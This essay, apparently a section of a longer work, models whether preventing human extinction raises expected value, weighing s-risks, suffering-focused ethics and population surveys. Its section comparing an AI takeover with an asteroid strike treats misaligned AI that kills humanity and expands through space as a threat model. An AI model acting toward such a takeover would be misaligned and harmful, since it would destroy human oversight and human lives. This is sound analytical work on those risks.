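A bad future can be repaired only if someone has the power to change it and wants to do so. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people who would choose not to settle space for moral reasons would probably settle it fairly humanely if they did. They expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, that would make worse decisions than people could make today.

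*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several versions of this reply. In one, from *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that futures with s-risks tend to be ones in which typical human values have lost control, so survival alone doesn't preserve the ability to act on those values. If people settle space before reflecting enough on what they want, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate later. AI systems that permanently disempowered humanity could also cause s-risks.

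In the model, this means that e is lowest where b is highest. Suppose nine in ten bad futures have a b of 2 and a 90% chance of repair, while the rest have a b of 182 and no chance of repair. The average b is still 20, and the average chance of repair is 81%, well above the threshold of 0.55. But repair removes only about 8% of the expected harm, because nearly all of that harm comes from the futures that cannot be repaired. The expected value of survival is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 × 18.38, or about −0.94. The formula should use the share of total harm that repair would remove as e, and the average chance of repair can be a very poor estimate of that share.

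How much this matters depends on which futures contain most of the harm. If the futures with a 90% chance of repair accounted for four fifths of the harm, repair would remove 72% of it, and survival would have a positive expected value even if nobody could repair the rest. Suffering that an open society causes by accident may belong in the repairable group. For instance, people who discovered that their digital workers feel pain might redesign them. But they would have to care enough to do so, and factory farming has persisted even though its effects on animals are well known.

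A dictator might also have a change of heart. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers an argument that very rich rulers would eventually spend most of their resources doing good. Extra wealth adds less and less to a person's own comfort, while a moral cause can absorb far more money before the benefits of spending decline. Even a ruler with weak moral motives might therefore devote most of a galaxy to moral ends. But those ends could be mistaken, such as building endless temples to a favoured god, and rulers could avoid arguments that might change their minds. MacAskill adds that dictators needn't justify their views to anyone, and that people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic. A low e for dictatorships seems reasonable, though zero would be too confident.

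Free and thoughtful survivors might also choose not to make the repairs that a person today hopes for. A comment on the forum essay says they might accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or favour harsh punishment. Another warns of "option disvalue", because a civilisation that keeps its options open could still lose control and end up in the worst future. This would lower g in the model, because some futures that began well would turn out badly.

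None of this removes option value entirely. In another passage the essay quotes, Lukas Gloor thinks option value still makes preventing extinction considerably more important, partly because future people may discover facts that change which risks seem worst. The essay rejects the conclusion that anyone should make extinction more likely, and recommends working to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

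Some of that work would have to happen before lock-in, since rulers who will never use the option to repair are unlikely to create it for others. More time before the launch of a superintelligence might help. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. Keeping e high may therefore require a limited lock-in that permanently prevents anyone from closing those routes to change.

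## How much the worst outcomes weigh against the best

Even if the best and worst futures lasted equally long and held equally many people, the badness ratio, b, would depend on how bad the worst lives are, how good the best ones are, and how much moral weight suffering deserves. These are questions about the value of outcomes, so they are separate from risk aversion, which concerns how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

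### What zero means

A moment of experience or a life can have a value below zero, as a whole future can. A moment is below zero if it is worse than being unconscious for the same length of time, and a life is below zero if its bad parts outweigh its good ones.

Health economists measure something close to this zero, because they need to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. They usually give full health a value of 1 and being dead a value of 0. In the time trade-off method, a respondent imagines ten years in a poor state of health and decides how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is four, the state has a value of 4/10, or 0.4.

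Nobody can live for a negative number of years, so this procedure can't produce a value below zero. Researchers therefore first ask whether the respondent would rather die immediately than live in the state, which *Time trade-off* calls a sorting question. For respondents who would, the version in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* adds ten years in full health before ten years in the bad state. If a respondent considers this combination only as good as seven healthy years, they would give up three healthy years to avoid the bad state, so its value is (7 − 10)/10 = −0.3.

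*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues, 2026) used this method with a representative sample of the British public. The questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, each with five levels of severity. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, which summarises the interviews with 1,200 adults, gives a value of −0.567 for the worst state, with the most severe problems in all five areas. The previous British figure, from the 1990s, was −0.594.

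These answers don't show that b is about 0.57, because full health is not the happiest possible life and the questionnaire doesn't describe anything like torture. The method also limits how negative an answer can be. Respondents who would rather die at once than have ten healthy years followed by ten bad ones receive a value of −1, which *New methods for modelling EQ-5D-5L value sets* interprets as "−1 or lower", since they might have given up more healthy years if they had had more to give. Under an older procedure without this limit, a state gets a value of −19 if someone thinks nine and a half healthy years only just make up for six months in it. *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants* notes that researchers have questioned whether such extreme values belong on the same scale as the positive ones. Some respondents never give a value below zero, perhaps because they don't believe any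 state of health is worse than being dead.

Averages of negative values can also mislead. Some researchers found that these averages hardly changed as health states became more severe, and doubted that the method was measuring anything. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, proposed that this happens because people start to call a state worse than dead at different levels of severity. Suppose two people value one state at −0.5 and +0.1, and a more severe state at −0.7 and −0.1 respectively. Both think the second state is worse, yet the average of the negative values rises from −0.5 to −0.4, because it now includes the second person's value.

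Patients also rate some states as worse than death. For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Emily Rubin and colleagues interviewed 180 people aged 60 or over in a Philadelphia hospital. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 68.9% rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death, and 67.2% said the same of needing a breathing tube to live. More than 70% thought life in a wheelchair was somewhat or much better than death. Advisory Board's *What's worse than death?* (2016) reports the researchers' warning that patients may underestimate their ability to adapt. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments* adds that people who call a condition worse than death may not literally mean that someone in it would rather be dead.

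This evidence suggests that experience can fall below zero, but death is an imperfect substitute for never existing. A person who dies loses plans and relationships and leaves others to grieve, so a life might be worth continuing even if it would not have been worth starting. In the wager, zero is the value of an empty future, in which nobody loses anything by being absent.

### Whether pleasure could be as great as pain

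Most people find it easier to imagine a pain that would ruin a life than a pleasure that would make up for it. Carl Shulman argues in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) that this reflects human evolution and tells us little about what is possible. An animal that is killed loses all its future offspring at once, while a single act of mating gains it comparatively little. Natural selection therefore favored making the pain of a deadly injury more intense than the pleasure of sex, but designers of artificial minds would not face that constraint.

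Shulman imagines computer hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and hardware designed to produce as much pain as possible, which he calls dolorium. His default assumption is that hedonium yields as much pleasure per joule as dolorium yields pain. A future would then be good overall if it contained moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and he thinks even quite weak benevolence could be enough to achieve this.

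A simple formula shows what his assumption implies for b. Let E₁ be the energy that the good future spends on happiness over its whole history, and E₂ the energy that the bad future spends on suffering. If w is the moral weight of a unit of suffering relative to a unit of happiness, then

b = w × (D × E₂)/(H × E₁).

Even if happiness and suffering take the same resources to produce, b can be far from 1. If D = H and w = 1, b equals E₂/E₁. An AI with a reversed goal, as in Tomasik's SignFlip, might devote nearly all its resources to suffering. If the good future devoted only a hundredth as much to happiness, b would be 100. If instead suffering were only a by-product in the bad future, and took up a hundredth of the resources that happiness did in the good future, b would be 0.01.

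In the comments, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that intense pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage because damage is easy to detect in one part of the body, and that artificial minds need not share that link. Another reader doubted that either substance would exist in large amounts, since competition favours those who use resources to reproduce. In that case, b would depend mostly on how working minds feel, and the pressures that made human pain so intense might return.

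Human experience suggests that pleasure can be very intense. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Assadi, quotes Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. But in the article's informal polls, people were generally unwilling to accept an even chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Fear of death and a failure to imagine pleasures nobody has felt may each explain some of this reluctance.

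Simon Knutsson questions whether it is meaningful to compare the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain. In his reply to Shulman (2017), he asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, with "fearons" and "pridons" as the units. Nobody can answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and he thinks pleasure and pain raise the same problem. One proposal is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes someone can detect. A machine could then score highly by passing through a great many tiny steps without suffering especially badly. Knutsson also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. The most efficient hardware might produce a vast amount of mild pleasure, while pain could still reach far greater extremes.

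His objection applies to large values of b as much as to small ones, because anyone who claims that the worst future is a thousand times as bad as the best is good also needs a unit. The practical alternative is to infer the unit from people's choices, such as how much pleasure they would need in return for accepting a given pain. But these choices may already reflect a judgement that suffering matters more, so they can't cleanly separate the intensity of an experience from its moral weight.

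### Why suffering might matter more

Suffering-focused views give reducing suffering special priority over creating happiness. A moderate version uses a higher w but still lets enough happiness compensate for any suffering.

This does not hold on stronger versions. On one view, no amount of happiness compensates for extreme suffering, so a future with any such suffering is worse than an empty one. Magnus Vinding, who argues that happiness can never outweigh suffering, expects a vast future to contain a great deal of extreme suffering even if it avoids s-risks. For someone who accepts both that view and his forecast, nearly every surviving future is worse than extinction, and the good share, g, is close to zero whatever the value of b. Lukas Gloor's tranquilism goes further in one respect. On this view, a mind free from any craving or disturbance is already in the best possible state, so a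 blissful future is no better than an empty one. The denominator of b, the value of the good future above that of an empty one, is then zero.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022), Vinding accepts that evolution probably made avoiding disaster more important than achieving success, but denies that this settles how much happiness is worth. He argues that even if the greatest pleasure were as intense as the worst pain, they might not matter equally. Someone in agony urgently needs help, whereas nobody is harmed when a happy being is never created. If happiness could outweigh suffering, it would be right in principle to torture some beings for the pleasure of others, provided the pleasure were great enough. Defenders of equal weight often reply that such cases are unrealistic, but Vinding points out that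 a choice between preventing extreme suffering and creating more happy beings has a similar structure.

He also thinks that limited experience is no reason to give pleasure and pain equal weight, since most people have felt neither at its most extreme. Evolution may also have biased people towards optimism. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher whom Vinding quotes, believes that humans have an "existence bias" that makes them want to keep living almost no matter what. This could make people think that happiness can justify suffering when it can't.

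The stronger views also face objections. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, consider a life that is 95% happiness and 5% suffering. A strict negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, must judge it worse than no life at all, even if the person living it is glad to be alive. Vinding replies that some people in the worst pain declare that nothing could ever compensate for it, and that adding up pleasure and pain overrides their judgement. But the same people may later judge that their lives were worth living, and it isn't obvious that the judgement made during the pain should prevail. Views on which happiness can compensate for a headache but not for torture face a further problem. Somewhere in a long series of pains, each slightly worse than the last, compensation must become impossible, and it is hard to explain why one small step should matter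 so much.

Even a strict negative utilitarian ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which actions are permissible. Caviola and colleagues note that people can think one state of the world is better than another and still believe it would be wrong to bring the better one about.

### How people trade happy lives against unhappy ones

Caviola and colleagues asked people in the United States about the zero point. In one experiment, 474 participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some always felt as if they were falling in love, and the others always felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said that about 76% would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. Another group, asked what share of each person's life would have to be happy, gave an average of 75%.

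This is roughly three happy people for every unhappy one, and applying the same trade-off to whole futures would make b about 3. Preventing extinction would then raise expected value only if g were above 0.75. But participants may have thought that the suffering of torture is more intense than the pleasure of love, in which case they could have given equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering.

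The next experiment, with 356 participants, used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss). The researchers varied how happy the happy people were and how unhappy the unhappy people were. The ratios below follow from the average percentages.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Happy share required | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 to 1 |
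| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.5 to 1 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 to 1 |

Participants seem to have given the scale's numbers only limited weight. If +100 is a hundred times as good as −1 is bad, one extremely happy person should make up for a hundred mildly unhappy ones, yet participants still wanted a majority to be happy. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about the enormous differences in magnitude that matter to the wager.

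A third experiment tried to separate intensity from moral weight. Its 278 participants read that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and equally intense, and that an hour of each would feel neutral overall to the people concerned. The average required share fell to about 61%, or roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, which is what equal weighting would imply. Many people seem to weigh happiness and suffering equally once they accept that the intensities match, while others still give suffering somewhat more weight.

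The difference was not statistically significant when 157 participants instead judged adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant that the world would be equally good, they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.06 on average and an extremely unhappy one 3.08, which are 1.06 above and 0.92 below the midpoint. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in this result because he expects people's answers to depend heavily on which other populations they could choose.

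People are much less willing to cause suffering themselves for the sake of happiness. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it. The least anyone would accept was 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one said no number of people would be enough. These answers may reflect a reluctance to hurt someone rather than a belief about which world is better, and 14 people are too few to support a general conclusion.

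The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that the main experiments support a focus on futures with very many miserable beings. The average responses do support giving suffering some extra weight, but weights between 1.5 and 4.5 would reverse the wager only for someone who put g below about 0.82, or who thought the bad future contained far more suffering than the good one contained happiness. Ordinary intuitions about large populations are also an unreliable way to set b. Participants preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, although they favored the better total more strongly when asked to reflect.

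### A ceiling on goodness and no floor under badness

Happiness and suffering might also add up differently as a population grows. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people who are free, wonderfully happy and at peace. It seems absurd to trade this world for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that it already has a large share of all possible value. One way to model this is to add up everyone's welfare and pass the total through a function that flattens as it approaches a ceiling, so that further happiness always adds value, but less and less.

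The same reasoning is much less attractive for suffering. Suppose the whole solar system supports a huge number of beings in agony, and a new technology would either end their existence painlessly or multiply their number by ten. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the technology is an improvement only if the chance of the increase is below 10%. (The article mistakenly applies this threshold to the chance of a painless end, which reverses the test.) If there were a limit to how bad an outcome could be, multiplying a large enough amount of suffering by ten would hardly matter. MacAskill and Assadi therefore think that badness has no limit, even if goodness does.

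Together, the two claims produce an extreme b. There are roughly 10²² star systems that a civilisation from Earth could reach. If a utopia in one of them is already close to the ceiling, filling the others with happiness adds almost nothing. But if each system devoted to suffering is at least as bad as the utopia is good, filling all of them makes the future at least 10²² times as bad. Give the best future a value of 1 and the worst −10²², and let q be the probability of the worst, given survival. The expected value of survival is then at most

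(1 − q) − q × 10²²,

which is negative for any q above about one in 10²². It is hard to see what evidence could justify a probability lower than that.

MacAskill and Assadi observe that promoting human extinction might then be one of the best things to do, but they don't endorse this conclusion. They present it as a problem for people who use a ceiling on value to argue that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority. The simplest way to avoid this conclusion is to give up the ceiling. Happiness spread across 10²² star systems would then count in full, and the number of systems would cancel out of b.

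There are independent reasons to doubt the ceiling. It makes the value of an action today depend on how happy ancient societies or distant aliens were, because their happiness affects how close the universe already is to its limit. The intuition behind the ceiling may also be unreliable, since people have trouble responding to large numbers. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people would pay about as much to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000. A similar insensitivity could make a utopia of a trillion people seem hardly better than one of 100 billion, but it would not explain why the same people can see that a larger hell is much worse.

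### Uncertainty about b depends on the unit

Few people are certain which of these moral views is right. Suppose someone has 90% credence in a view on which b is 1 and 10% credence in a view on which b is 1,000. The obvious approach is to take the average:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9.

This average assumes that the good future is worth the same amount, +1, on both views, and that they disagree only about how bad the bad future is. But one could equally assume that the bad future is worth −1 on both views. The good future is then worth 1 on the first view and 0.001 on the second, with an average of

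0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9001.

The effective ratio is 1/0.9001, or about 1.1. If g is 0.9, good futures are nine times as likely as bad ones. Preventing extinction then lowers expected value when happiness is the fixed unit but raises it when suffering is, even though the person's credences and the probabilities are the same in both cases.

The ratios alone can't determine which calculation is right. A view on which b is 1,000 could mean that suffering is a thousand times as important as most people think, or that happiness is a thousandth as important. The difference doesn't affect what someone certain of the view should do, but it does affect what someone weighing it against another view should do, because the stakes are enormous under the first description and modest under the second.

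Uncertainty about facts is easier to handle because it is clear which side of the ratio is uncertain, whereas rival moral views may have no common unit. If someone knows how good the good future would be but thinks there is a 10% chance that the bad one would have a thousand times as many victims, the average of 100.9 is correct. If they know the number of victims but are unsure whether intense happiness is possible, the figure of 1.1 is correct.

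Philosophers have proposed several ways to supply one, and MacAskill and Assadi list five. There is no consensus about which is right, or about whether such comparisons are meaningful at all. Four of them give these results in the example:

| Method | What all moral views must agree on | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best-zero | The distance from zero to the best outcome | 100.9 |
| Worst-zero | The distance from zero to the worst outcome | 1.11 |
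| Range | The distance from the worst outcome to the best | 1.22 |
| Variance | How widely values are spread across outcomes | 1.19 |

The variance figure assumes that the good future, extinction and the bad future count equally when measuring the spread. The remaining method, standard value, sets the difference in value between two specified outcomes to be the same on every view. The two outcomes might be the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe. If the second view gives extra weight to every pain, using the same value for the stubbed toe on both views fixes the value of suffering, and the ratio is about 1.1. If it gives extra weight only to extreme suffering, the stubbed toe and ordinary happiness can each have the same value on both views, and the ratio is 100.9.

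The choice also affects how surveys are interpreted. Suppose one participant requires 50% of people to be happy and another requires 99%. Their ratios are 1 and 99, which average 50. But their percentages average 74.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.9. Averaging the percentages is mathematically the same as using the range method, so the ratios calculated from Caviola and colleagues' averages already depend on that method.

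Methods that allow the stakes to be enormous on some views can give those views too much influence. MacAskill and Assadi raise this problem for theories about how good the best uses of resources could be, and it also applies to b. With happiness as the unit, a 10% credence in a b of 1,000 contributes 100 to the average. A 1% credence in a b of 100,000 contributes 1,000, and a 0.1% credence in a b of ten million contributes 10,000. Unless credence falls at least as fast as b rises, less plausible views have more influence. Fixing the unit of suffering instead prevents this but creates the opposite problem, because a slight credence in a view on which happiness is vastly more important can then dominate.

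The range method avoids both problems by giving every view the same total distance between best and worst. The drawback is that, given equal credence, a view on which very little is at stake has as much influence as one on which almost everything is.

The difference is greatest for the view that nothing compensates for extreme suffering, which makes b infinite. If happiness is the unit, any credence above zero in that view makes the average b infinite, as in Pascal's wager. If suffering is the unit, 10% credence in that view and 90% in a b of 1 raise the effective ratio only to 1.11.

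## Whether preventing extinction raises or lowers expected value

Whether preventing extinction raises expected value in the three-outcome model depends on the good share, g, and the badness ratio, b. No reliable figures exist for either, so the published debate is mostly about whether the total is positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that it is positive. Anthony DiGiovanni wrote a rebuttal in 2021, and Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, doubts that the expected value of human expansion into space is high enough to make preventing extinction the priority. All three count the welfare of every being affected and focus on futures with space settlement.

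### Extending the present into space

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine that humanity settles space without changing much. They think the average human life is probably good, since most people report more positive emotions than negative ones, and that the average life on a factory farm is probably bad. The lives of wild animals are harder to assess. There are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders for every living human, and most small animals die young and painfully.

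Brauner and Grosse-Holz's mathematical model gives a positive total if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but a negative one if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. The choice between the rules depends partly on how much an insect feels, which nobody knows, and partly on how much such feelings matter. Changing other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result, so they draw no conclusion from it.

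DiGiovanni is more worried about settlers taking wildlife with them or simulating it. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they fill a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals adds, on average, one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering. This could cancel the good that surviving humans might do by ending such suffering on Earth. Both numbers are guesses, and the argument assumes that wild animals' lives are bad overall.

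Past progress is a reason for optimism, but Anthis points out that it has mostly benefited a narrow range of beings, and most future beings may not resemble them. Even among people, greater wealth has not clearly brought greater happiness. In the US General Social Survey, reported happiness has changed little since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### What future agents will want

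Brauner and Grosse-Holz's more general argument is a version of the argument from motives, which says that agents who want good outcomes should far outnumber those who want bad ones. They add that agents who don't share people's considered values will usually be indifferent to them rather than opposed. For example, an AI that only wants paperclips has nothing against happy lives.

Indifferent agents could still cause suffering as a side effect, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect deliberate good to outweigh it. Agents who care about others could design minds to be as happy as possible, whereas indifferent agents would design minds to do useful work. Any suffering in those working minds would probably be far less intense than deliberately created suffering. The value of a good future would then far exceed the disvalue of most bad ones, so b would usually be well below 1. At b = 0.1, preventing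 extinction raises expected value if g is above about 0.09, even if most futures in which humanity survives would be bad.

This is mainly a factual claim, and it depends on how rare deliberate cruelty is and how easy it is to create something good. Many people who work on AI safety believe that a good future needs much more than pleasure, perhaps including friendship, knowledge and variety. DiGiovanni argues that if they are right, value is difficult to produce, because a future that lacks one ingredient may be worth little, whereas suffering doesn't require such a combination. He cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who judged that a world of intense but mindless pleasure would not be very good, while a world of intense physical pain would be very bad. Someone who accepts this should have a lower g or a higher b than someone who thinks pleasure alone is enough, even if they both predict that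 future agents will do the same things.

DiGiovanni also doubts that wiser descendants will necessarily create a good future. Civilisations that value the spread of life will tend to spread further than those that don't, whether or not those lives are good. Their members may also share the existence bias that Metzinger describes.

Anthis focuses on whether the beings who can suffer will have any power. If most of them can leave a bad situation or bargain for a better one, the future is likely to be better than if most are small digital minds under someone else's control. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that powerless beings could greatly outnumber powerful ones, but think that even slight concern for the powerless could prevent most of their suffering without making them much less useful. This disagreement is almost entirely factual, and current evidence about digital minds can't settle it.

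### Disagreements about value

DiGiovanni accepts that preventing extinction probably has positive expected value for a utilitarian who doesn't give suffering much more weight than happiness. His main objection is to that moral view, because it leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The total view adds up everyone's happiness and subtracts their suffering. It implies that for any world of very happy people with no suffering, there is a better world in which even more people live in agony, provided it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

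Giving suffering ten times as much weight doesn't avoid this conclusion, since ten times as many barely good lives would still make up for the agony. DiGiovanni therefore favours stronger views, like Vinding's, on which no amount of happiness can compensate for extreme suffering. On those views, an optimistic forecast about average welfare would not change the result.

Anthis, by contrast, uses the total view and gives a unit of suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness, so his doubts are mostly about facts. He lists arguments on each side, scores their strength and combines the scores in several ways. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and it is almost never highly positive. These percentages show how the answer changes with the method of combining subjective scores, not how likely the future is to be bad. Many of the arguments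 also overlap, so a method can easily count the same evidence twice.

He concludes that people should put less effort into preventing extinction and more into improving the futures in which humanity survives. This could hold even if preventing extinction raised expected value slightly, because other uses of the same resources could be better. He also thinks people should sometimes treat speculative estimates close to zero as if they were zero.

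If the total is negative, DiGiovanni defends only the choice to work on something other than preventing extinction. He rejects trying to make extinction more likely, because violence would discredit efforts to reduce suffering and destroy cooperation with people who have other values, and an attempt that failed to kill everyone could leave a more dangerous world. When someone raised the same possibility in *Discussion Thread*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, another participant replied that it would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as those against lying and killing.

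Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on the value of the far future. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points to the premature deaths of everyone alive at the time, 7.6 billion people when it was written. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes theorists who think humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future people. The three-outcome model leaves out this second kind of value, and the deaths of the present generation count for very little in a total that covers billions of years. Someone who thinks it wrong to let those deaths be outweighed disagrees with how the model adds up value.

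### What happens after humanity is gone

The extinction baseline leaves out any later civilisation that aliens or another species from Earth might build. Other animals would probably survive an asteroid strike that killed every human, and one species might develop technology during the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect both kinds of civilisation to be worse than a human one by human standards, because their values would have less in common with ours.

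The possibility that another civilisation would replace humanity matters most to pessimists. Suppose human settlement would produce 4 units of value and 6 of disvalue, for a total of −2. Another civilisation would also produce 10 units, but with half the ratio of value to disvalue, which gives 2.5 − 7.5 = −5. If there is a 50% chance that it replaces humanity, extinction is worth −2.5, so preventing extinction raises expected value by 0.5 instead of lowering it by 2. For an optimist who expects 9 units of value and 1 of disvalue from humanity, the same assumptions make the replacement worth about +6.4, so preventing extinction adds about 4.8 instead of 8.

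In DiGiovanni's simpler version of the pessimist's condition, preventing extinction is an improvement only if the civilisation that might replace humanity would be more than 1/p times as bad as humanity, where p is the chance of replacement. Tomasik's calculation about aliens has the same structure. DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence supports a large enough difference, since humanity is the only known technological species. A later civilisation would also have less time to expand, and one with very different values might create little that humans would consider good or bad. If the replacement in the example produced 3 units instead of 10, with the same ratio, extinction would be worth −0.75 and preventing it would again lower expected value.

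Humanity's survivors might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a rough estimate of this effect for someone who cares only about reducing disvalue. They guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains things of moral concern, and that altruistic agents would then spend a quarter of their resources relieving what is bad. They also assume that the ratio of future spending on altruistic aims to spending on directly opposed ones will be 40. The suffering relieved is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 40 = 2 times the suffering created. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10, because some people who mean to help would do so by spreading more life. The result is then at most 0.5, which reverses the conclusion. The break-even ratio is 20, and there is little evidence on whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

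### An AI takeover compared with an asteroid strike

Unlike an asteroid, an AI that kills everyone may itself survive, expand through space and create digital minds to do its work. As Anthis notes, expansion from Earth could also affect alien civilisations by restricting their growth, attacking them or rescuing them.

Whether an AI takeover that kills every human counts as extinction depends on the definition. *Discussion Thread* (2025) defined extinction as the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, so the death of every human would not count if the AI survived. One participant ignored this definition because it was so far from the ordinary meaning. An organiser then suggested that a takeover should count as extinction if the AI had no consciousness or moral value. Someone else objected that people with different moral views would then disagree about which outcomes were extinctions.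 An expected-value calculation can avoid the question of definition by giving each outcome its own value.

Let H be the expected value of a future under human control, including both good and bad possibilities. Let A be the expected value after an AI takeover, and E the expected value after an asteroid strike. People who survive an asteroid threat may still lose control to an AI later, and t is the probability that they do. Preventing a small probability d of each disaster then changes expected value by:

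- asteroid strike: d[(1 − t)H + tA − E]
- AI takeover: d[H − A]

The following figures are invented, with H = 0.5, t = 0.4 and E = 0. They show the change in expected value for each unit of probability moved.

| Value after AI takeover (A) | Preventing an asteroid strike | Preventing an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| −1 | −0.10 | +1.50 |
| +0.6 | +0.54 | −0.10 |

If a takeover would be worse than an empty world, preventing one can be very valuable even when preventing an asteroid strike is not. Even someone who expects human control to go badly could want to prevent a takeover, because the alternative to human control is then worth A instead of zero. If H were −0.2 and A were −0.5, preventing a takeover would still add 0.3. In the last row, the AI creates a better future than humans would.

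Whether A is above or below H therefore matters most, and the sources disagree about it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think almost every moral view would prefer a future based on human values to one based on an AI's arbitrary values. DiGiovanni tentatively expects AI settlers to cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Anthis considers the comparison extremely unclear. An AI with arbitrary values might create workers that suffer, but it would lack human motives such as revenge, and it might have no use for conscious minds.

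Preventing the two dangers also has different side effects. Work against pandemics and nuclear war often also prevents lesser catastrophes that could leave a worse civilisation behind. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate very roughly that this adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. They don't extend the argument to misaligned AI, which they consider more likely to kill everyone than to cause a catastrophe from which humanity recovers. DiGiovanni replies that people who value stability or cooperation could promote them directly. For non-AI causes, Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the overall expected value "robustly positive", but that is too confident because the result depends on t and A in the formula.

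### Maxipok and the Dichotomy assumption

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that avoids comparing all these outcomes. He suggested that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule ignores differences among good futures and among catastrophes, so an empty world and a permanent future of misery count equally as failures.

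In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi argue that the best defence of Maxipok relies on an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the future will almost certainly fall into one of two groups of outcomes, one with low or near-zero value and the other with some specific high value. Actions can shift probability between the groups but can't move outcomes outside them. If value also varies very little within each group, the only important way to improve the future is to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

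One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. But a permanent dictator might never discover what is best, or might discover it and not care. Another argument is that the best uses of resources might be over a thousand times as valuable as most others, so any future without them would be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi find the evidence inconclusive. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences may be far better than the rest. But perceptions of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

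Even if the best uses of space are that much better, different groups could divide it. The future's value would then depend on how much territory went to groups that used it well, and could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum. Some groups might also use their territory to produce suffering. For the AI wager, this is the most serious problem with Dichotomy, because the value of futures could range from slightly negative to extremely negative. Work that made some of the worst futures less bad could be very valuable without making an OK outcome any more likely.

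### Measuring the gain from making failure less bad

MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's effect into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if it is avoided. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which the same time or money goes to waste. (This b is unrelated to the badness ratio.) The action changes expected value by

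(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first term, existential impact, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the gain from improving the futures without a catastrophe. In the paper's example, a strong world government prevents extinction but makes civilisation 5% less valuable. Its existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05. Maxipok favours the government because the principle is based only on existential impact.

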